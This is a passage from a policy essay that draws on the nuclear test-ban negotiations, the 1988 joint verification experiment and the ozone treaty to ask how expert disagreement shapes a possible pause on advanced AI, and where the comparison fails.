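The test-ban talks also show how a group can agree too easily. The first American policies rested on Bethe's 1958 panel, which had no seismologist, although the feasibility of a ban depended on seismology. Killian's committee had none until 1962. Jacobson and Stein suspect that hopes for a more orderly world kept the government's scientific advisers from properly qualifying their answers in 1958. Teller and Latter's objections forced the government to examine the problem and pay for the research that later improved monitoring.

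A later dispute shows how experts can settle a disagreement with a joint experiment. The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but in the 1980s American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Some seismologists replied that officials were misreading the signals from Soviet rock. Scientists proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both countries measured its yield with seismic waves and with instruments close to the explosion. The governments did this in 1988, found that the seismic method worked, and ratified the treaty in 1990. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits a few scientists with making ratification possible. Better relations between Washington and Moscow surely helped, but the experiment gave skeptics a reason to change their minds without having to trust the other side's experts.

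Jacobson and Stein recommend that leaders hear from several scientists and, ideally, watch those who disagree question each other. A single agreed statement may be easier to use, but it can hide the uncertainty and the reasons for it.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Nuclear tests were already causing harm when people argued about a ban. Scientists could measure strontium in milk, as they later measured the ozone hole. Nobody can measure a loss of control over AI that has not occurred, so each expert's judgment matters more, and a split among experts probably delays governments more. The biologists of 1974 won a pause over a harm they only foresaw, but they agreed with one another far more than AI researchers do and were asking laboratories to give up much less.

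Secrecy also works differently in AI. Bethe and Teller were on opposite sides, but both had security clearances and could examine much of the same secret evidence. In AI, companies hold the most important evidence, and the best-known scientists on both sides work outside the leading companies. Some of their disagreement may last only because they cannot test their views on the same unreleased models. Governments could reduce it by giving researchers from both sides access to those models, much as the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other access to nuclear tests in 1988.

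Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests by ordering his government to stop them, while a binding pause on private AI companies would probably need a law. That gives opponents more places to use expert doubts, including Congress and the courts. Private ownership did not prevent the ozone treaty. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs, and the heads of leading AI companies have similarly asked for a slowdown. But DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, and nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that would earn the companies as much.

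A limit on AI is also harder to define. A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't, and the Montreal Protocol listed the chemicals it controlled by name. An AI limit needs a threshold for computing power or ability, and experts have to choose it, so their disagreement affects what the rule bans.

The negotiators of 1963 avoided their worst technical dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Governments could do the same with AI by starting with uses that hardly anyone defends. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. LeCun and Hinton could both support that. This agreement would not slow the development of more powerful AI, just as the 1963 treaty did not stop the laboratories from designing new warheads.
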